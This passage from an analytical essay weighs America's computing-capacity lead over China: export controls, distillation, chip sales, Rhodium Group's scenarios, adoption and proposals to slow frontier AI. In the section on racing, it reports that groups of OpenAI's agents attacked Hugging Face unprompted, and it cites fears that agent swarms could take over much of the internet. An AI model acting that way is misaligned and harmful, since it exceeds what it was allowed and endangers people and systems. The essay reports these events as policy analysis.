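If the leading company progresses 1.9 times as fast as the Chinese company (r = 1.9), the Chinese company falls another 5.7 months behind each year. After two years, the present lag of three to seven months would grow to 14 to 18 months, well within Anthropic's range. Pilz and Khan put the leading company's advantage in computing capacity at 10 to 1 rather than 3.5 to 1. Under the square-root rule, r would then be about 3.2, and the lag after two years would be 19 to 23 months.

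Chinese developers' measured lag in cybersecurity shrank between 2025 and 2026, even though American developers have had far more computing capacity for years. Faster American research should have made the lag grow, but enough methods, model outputs and rented chips seem to have reached Chinese companies to cancel that advantage.

Anthropic attributes this to distillation and to gaps in the export controls, and thinks the lead would grow if the US stopped the distillation and closed the gaps. This explanation is reasonable but probably gives Chinese researchers too little credit. Kyle Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that distillation can improve a model only so much, and that American researchers recognise real innovations in Chinese papers. Published methods would keep spreading even if the US closed every loophole.

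Theft could also weaken a country's lead. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal a model's weights, and cites RAND's finding that the leading companies are not on course to keep out a government attacker. A thief would still need chips to run the stolen model, so a lead in capacity would survive a theft better than a lead in models.

If the second premise is right and models do more of the research, the future could differ from the past. Rhodium Group says the fundamental question is whether AI that builds its own successors without human help would give the frontrunner a decisive lead or have effects that arrive gradually. Such AI does not exist yet, and the evidence on how much today's models speed up research is disputed.

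National totals may also be the wrong thing to compare. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, argues that what matters is whether China can concentrate enough chips in at least one company. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies together could use 2.8 million H100e, compared with OpenAI's 1.7 million. A Chinese project that pooled all of that capacity would have had more than any single American developer.

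Pooling would be hard. More than a third of that capacity was rented abroad, where the new American rule threatens it, and the data centre at Horinger, one of China's largest, has only about 81,000 H100e. CSIS thinks that China can match training runs that use 100,000 chips, and possibly 300,000 to 500,000, but that a leading model will require millions by 2030. Pooling would therefore help China less each year unless its supply of chips grew quickly.

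The value of a lead in computing capacity also depends on how soon AI becomes decisive. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that the crucial period will be 2027 and 2028, while China's chipmakers are still behind. In that case, a chip factory that opens in Shanghai in 2030 would come too late, but it could matter more than the present lead if AI's effects build up over decades.

### Whether selling chips keeps China dependent

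Jensen Huang of Nvidia expects gradual effects, and he draws the opposite conclusion about chip sales. His case for selling chips such as the H200 to China can be set out like this:

1. Chinese companies will buy American chips if they can.
2. Each purchase takes money and customers away from Huawei, which then improves more slowly.
3. The US could later threaten to stop the supply, and China would make concessions to keep it.
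4. China can't use the extra capacity to overtake the US in the meantime.

Chinese executives have said that access to advanced chips matters greatly to their companies. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, quoted by Egan, said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". According to Anthropic, an executive at one of China's big cloud companies called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge". But the Chinese government can stop companies from buying the chips they want, and it apparently told approved buyers to wait before taking Nvidia's H200s.

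The same cloud executive dismissed the idea that chip imports would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency. If the executive is right, selling chips to China would strengthen Chinese AI without holding Huawei back, and the second premise is false. But Anthropic, which chose the quotation to support its case for export controls, competes with the Chinese companies that would get the chips, and Nvidia would profit from selling them.

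Chan gives better evidence for Huang's side. He says the American restrictions sped up China's chip programme. Chinese makers had 41% of their home market for AI chips in 2025, up from at most 10% before 2023. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV lithography machine, although commercial use is probably years away.

Anthropic replies that Beijing started its main chip programmes years before the controls, and cites a forecast that Huawei's output will equal 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. This is compatible with Chan's facts, because Chinese makers have taken a larger share of a market that the controls have kept small, while falling further behind in total output.

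Anthropic also worries that access to American chips could let China export more of its own. In one of its scenarios for 2028, Chinese companies use American chips at home and export older Chinese hardware to poorer countries, along with cheap models that are good enough for most customers. Selling chips to China to make it dependent on the US could therefore lead other countries to depend on China. Because memory is so scarce, large exports of Chinese hardware seem unlikely before 2028.

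American leverage over China depends on how China gets its computing capacity. Chips that Nvidia has already sold keep working after the United States bans further sales, so the threat of a ban affects only China's ability to repair and expand its capacity. A cloud company can cut off access to rented chips the same day. Renting therefore gives the United States more leverage than selling, as long as the cloud company obeys American law.

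### Rhodium Group's two scenarios

On 2 December, Rhodium Group published two scenarios that quantify this choice. It defines the gap as the AI computing capacity installed in the United States divided by all the capacity available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. This ratio compares America's hosted capacity with China's used capacity, as defined earlier. If American cloud companies served Chinese customers from data centres in the US, the same chips would count towards both countries' totals.

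In the transactional scenario, President Trump lets Chinese companies keep renting American chips but channels the business through American hyperscalers. In the strict scenario, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on remote access and smuggling and withdraw the licences for H200s. Both scenarios include closing smuggling routes and stopping unregulated rentals, which Rhodium Group considers necessary for any coherent policy.

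| Scenario | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7×, the peak | 5× | 3× |
| Strict | 12×, instead of 6× | 17× | 5× |

In the strict scenario, the gap in 2030 could be 17× or 5×, depending on Chinese production. Ratios exaggerate small changes when one side has very little capacity, which makes this scenario seem far more sensitive to Chinese production. The next table therefore shows the amount of Chinese capacity, with American capacity in 2030 set at 100 units in every case.

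| Chinese capacity in 2030, units | Slow production | Fast production | Difference made by production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 20 | 33 | 13 |
| Strict | 6 | 20 | 14 |
| Difference made by policy | 14 | 13 | |

Policy and production matter about equally, since strict enforcement removes 13 or 14 units from China and fast production adds 13 or 14. But the 2027 result depends almost entirely on enforcement, because China can't expand its factories much by then.

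This calculation assumes that American policy has no effect on Chinese production, which Huang disputes. If China's production grows fast only under strict enforcement, the right comparison is between the two cells with 20 units. The gap in 2030 would then be 5× under either policy, and strict enforcement would only have given the US a larger lead in the years before.

Washington would also have lost its leverage in the strict case with fast production, because almost all of China's 20 units would come from Chinese factories. In the transactional case with slow production, about 14 of the 20 would come from suppliers that Washington can influence.

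Beijing already gives its chip industry nearly all the support it can, so stricter American enforcement can add only limited urgency, and more money would not quickly get China high-bandwidth memory or EUV machines. Strict enforcement therefore looks better for the United States until about 2028. The advantage is much less certain for 2030, and Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* is rightly sceptical of the belief in Washington that the US can "lock in" its lead.

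If the leading American companies' capacity followed the national ratio, the square-root rule implies that doubling the gap from 6× to 12× would raise their relative research speed by only about 40%.

Rhodium Group thinks the US will most likely take a muddled path between the two scenarios, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House will stop it from committing to either. Huang resigned in November after leaks connected with Megaspeed and was back at Nvidia by 4 December. Nanos and colleagues don't expect his return to restore the old policy.

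### The argument that adoption and factories matter more

Chan questions whether the size of the gap matters so much. He accepts that the United States would have the decisive advantage if the outcome depended only on computing capacity and a race to human-level AI. But he says Chinese policymakers want AI mainly as a general-purpose technology for factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. The argument assumes that national power comes from using AI widely, that cheaper models slightly behind the best are good enough for that purpose, and that China is better at building the physical things AI will control.

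Efficiency makes the second assumption plausible. Chinese companies design models that activate only a small part of their weights for each token, and store the weights in 4-bit formats. Suppose American companies use six times as much capacity as Chinese companies, but American companies run models with 100 billion active parameters and Chinese companies run models with 32 billion, the number in Kimi K2.6. The Chinese models need about a third of the arithmetic per token, so American companies would produce only about twice as many tokens. American companies can also run small models, and the larger ones may finish tasks that the smaller ones can't.

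China's openly available models have also spread widely. Chan reports that they have passed American models in total downloads on Hugging Face. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. But downloads bring in little money, and a foreign company that runs Qwen on American chips adds nothing to China's computing capacity.

As evidence of China's lead in physical AI, Chan cites the Chinese company Unitree, which made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and the supply chains that robots share with electric cars and phones. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* also puts China ahead in physical AI and the US ahead in software and agents. China's lead in physical AI is promising but so far adds little to its national power. Five thousand robots are few compared with the millions of software agents that either country could run, and Chan considers two US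 companies, Google's Waymo and Tesla, the leaders in self-driving technology.

CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* finds that surveys disagree on whether China is adopting AI faster than the United States, depending on the questions and criteria they use. Cheap electricity is a more certain advantage for China, but it helps only if China has chips to power.

Adoption also depends on capacity more than Chan's argument suggests, because every company that adopts AI needs chips to run it. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts 77% of capacity in the United States and 12% in China, and argues that this lead matters more for wide use and experiments than for any single model. Parrack estimates a US lead of 9 to 1 and concludes that the US could run nine times as many AI workers as China even if Chinese models were just as good.

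Parrack thinks the American lead in deployment could be even larger than the lead in total capacity. Suppose the United States has 9 units of capacity and China has 1, half of which China spends on research. An American company could match that research with half a unit, leaving 8.5 units for deployment against China's 0.5, or 17 to 1. If four American companies each matched China's research, 7 units would be left, or 14 to 1. The economic value of so many extra AI agents depends on whether there is enough work they can do, and today they can't do large parts of most jobs.

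How long organisations take to adopt a new model may determine whether a lead in computing capacity gives a country a strategic advantage. If a factory needs two years to reorganise its work around AI, getting a model four months earlier makes little difference, and the country with better managers and engineers could come out ahead. Anthropic concedes that faster adoption in China could outweigh the disadvantage of weaker models. This would be much harder if China's models were two years behind.

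Cybersecurity is the clearest exception, because users can put a new model to work within weeks. With early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A Chinese analyst quoted by Anthropic wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. A lead of a few months could matter a great deal in this field if defenders install the fixes before attackers get a similar model.

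### The dangers of racing

A lead in computing capacity can provoke the conflict it was meant to deter if it frightens a rival. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report which warned that Beijing might act against Taiwan, or try to disrupt American AI, if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI. China could see a large American lead as a sign that its chance to act was running out. The United States would be vulnerable to a move against Taiwan, since nearly all its advanced chips come from there.

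There is no direct evidence that China is considering this, and a war would put its own economy at risk. But if the argument is right, more effective controls would give China a stronger motive to act before the gap widens further, which is a problem for supporters of strict controls.

Anthropic argues that a larger American lead would also make AI safer, because close competition with Chinese companies pushes developers to release models before testing them properly. But the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how a general concern about the misuse of AI narrowed into a concern about China. American companies also compete with each other, and that pressure would remain even if China fell far behind.

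Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since concluded that the companies should slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons: AI has begun to speed up its own development, and groups of OpenAI's agents attacked the platform Hugging Face without being instructed to. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He believes an extra year or two to make models safer could greatly reduce the risk.

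Amodei's plan has three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democracies would agree on standards and limits, and governments would then seek an agreement with countries such as China. According to Bauschard, Amodei thinks the democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. A lead in computing capacity would then be valuable mainly because it gives democracies time to slow down.

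### How much time the lead buys

America's measured lead over China in models is three to seven months, less than the year or two Amodei wants. Its lead in capacity could provide more time. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold lead in capacity amounts to one to two years, and Parrack argues that this multiyear lead, rather than the few months in research, is America's real advantage.

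By a rough calculation from Parrack's estimates, an American company with 3.5 times the computing capacity of an equally able Chinese rival could match the rival's research speed with 29% of its chips. If it slowed to that speed, a year's progress would take about 23 months, a delay of 11 months, and China would get no closer. Letting China catch up would add another three to seven months. The total delay would be 14 to 18 months, about what Amodei asks for.

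Several things could reduce the time an American company would gain by slowing to the Chinese pace. Its American competitors might not agree to slow down too, and weak security might let China close the remaining gap by copying. If dangerous abilities were only three months away, slowing to the Chinese pace would delay them by less than three more months. However, Chinese companies learn from American ones, so they might also slow down when they had less to copy.

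Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The 14-day wait is much shorter than the legal minimum of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also wants the US to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls.

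Critics disagree about whether Anthropic's plan to slow AI development gives up too much of the American lead or too little. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects to giving up any of it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk from AI very small would take many years, far longer than the lead allows, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but doesn't trust Amodei to set its speed, since Anthropic is winning it.

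Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the US should use the threat of throttling to reach one that binds both countries. That threat is credible only while China needs American technology, so the best use of the dependence Huang argues for might be to negotiate a slowdown, which he opposes.

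An account from Fudan University in Shanghai points out the strict limitations of an Anthropic initiative to pause frontier AI development. To China, an American offer to slow down together while the export controls stay in place could easily look like a request to accept the gap in computing capacity. The two governments have at least begun to talk. Before their September meeting, the Center for American Progress urged them to discuss the speed of AI development, and the White House has since taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

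### What each argument predicts for 2027 and 2028

These arguments are not all rivals, and more than one could be right. But they imply different things about the next two years.

| Argument | Expected by the end of 2028 | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A lead compounds | With strict enforcement, Chinese models fall more than 12 months behind | The lag stays under seven months despite strict enforcement |
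| Denial builds a competitor | With strict enforcement, Huawei makes far more than 1 million H100e a year using Chinese memory | Memory still holds Huawei to about that level |
| Sales keep China dependent | If the US offers good chips, Beijing allows large purchases and Chinese makers lose market share | Beijing refuses the chips, or Chinese makers grow just as fast |
| Adoption matters more | Chinese industry gains as much from AI as American industry, even if the lag grows | American productivity pulls ahead as the gap in capacity widens |
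| A lead is room to slow down | American companies slow their research and China doesn't overtake them | China takes the lead, or competition ends the slowdown |

There will be little evidence for or against the compounding argument in the first months of 2027. The new rule on remote access has barely taken effect, and models take months to train, so its effect on Chinese models should not appear before the middle of the year.

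A slowdown would make the lag harder to interpret. If American companies held their best models back for six months, the measured lag would shrink even if their real lead was growing. A fair comparison would use the date each company finished training its model, which outsiders rarely know. Embedded evaluators could confirm these dates for American companies, but China has no equivalent.

Huawei's memory supply may show sooner whether Huang is right. If the Chinese memory maker CXMT expands a year earlier than Epoch AI assumes, the controls are probably creating a competitor faster than their supporters expect. If CXMT expands late, the United States will keep a large lead in computing capacity through the years when the AI Futures Project expects AI to matter most.
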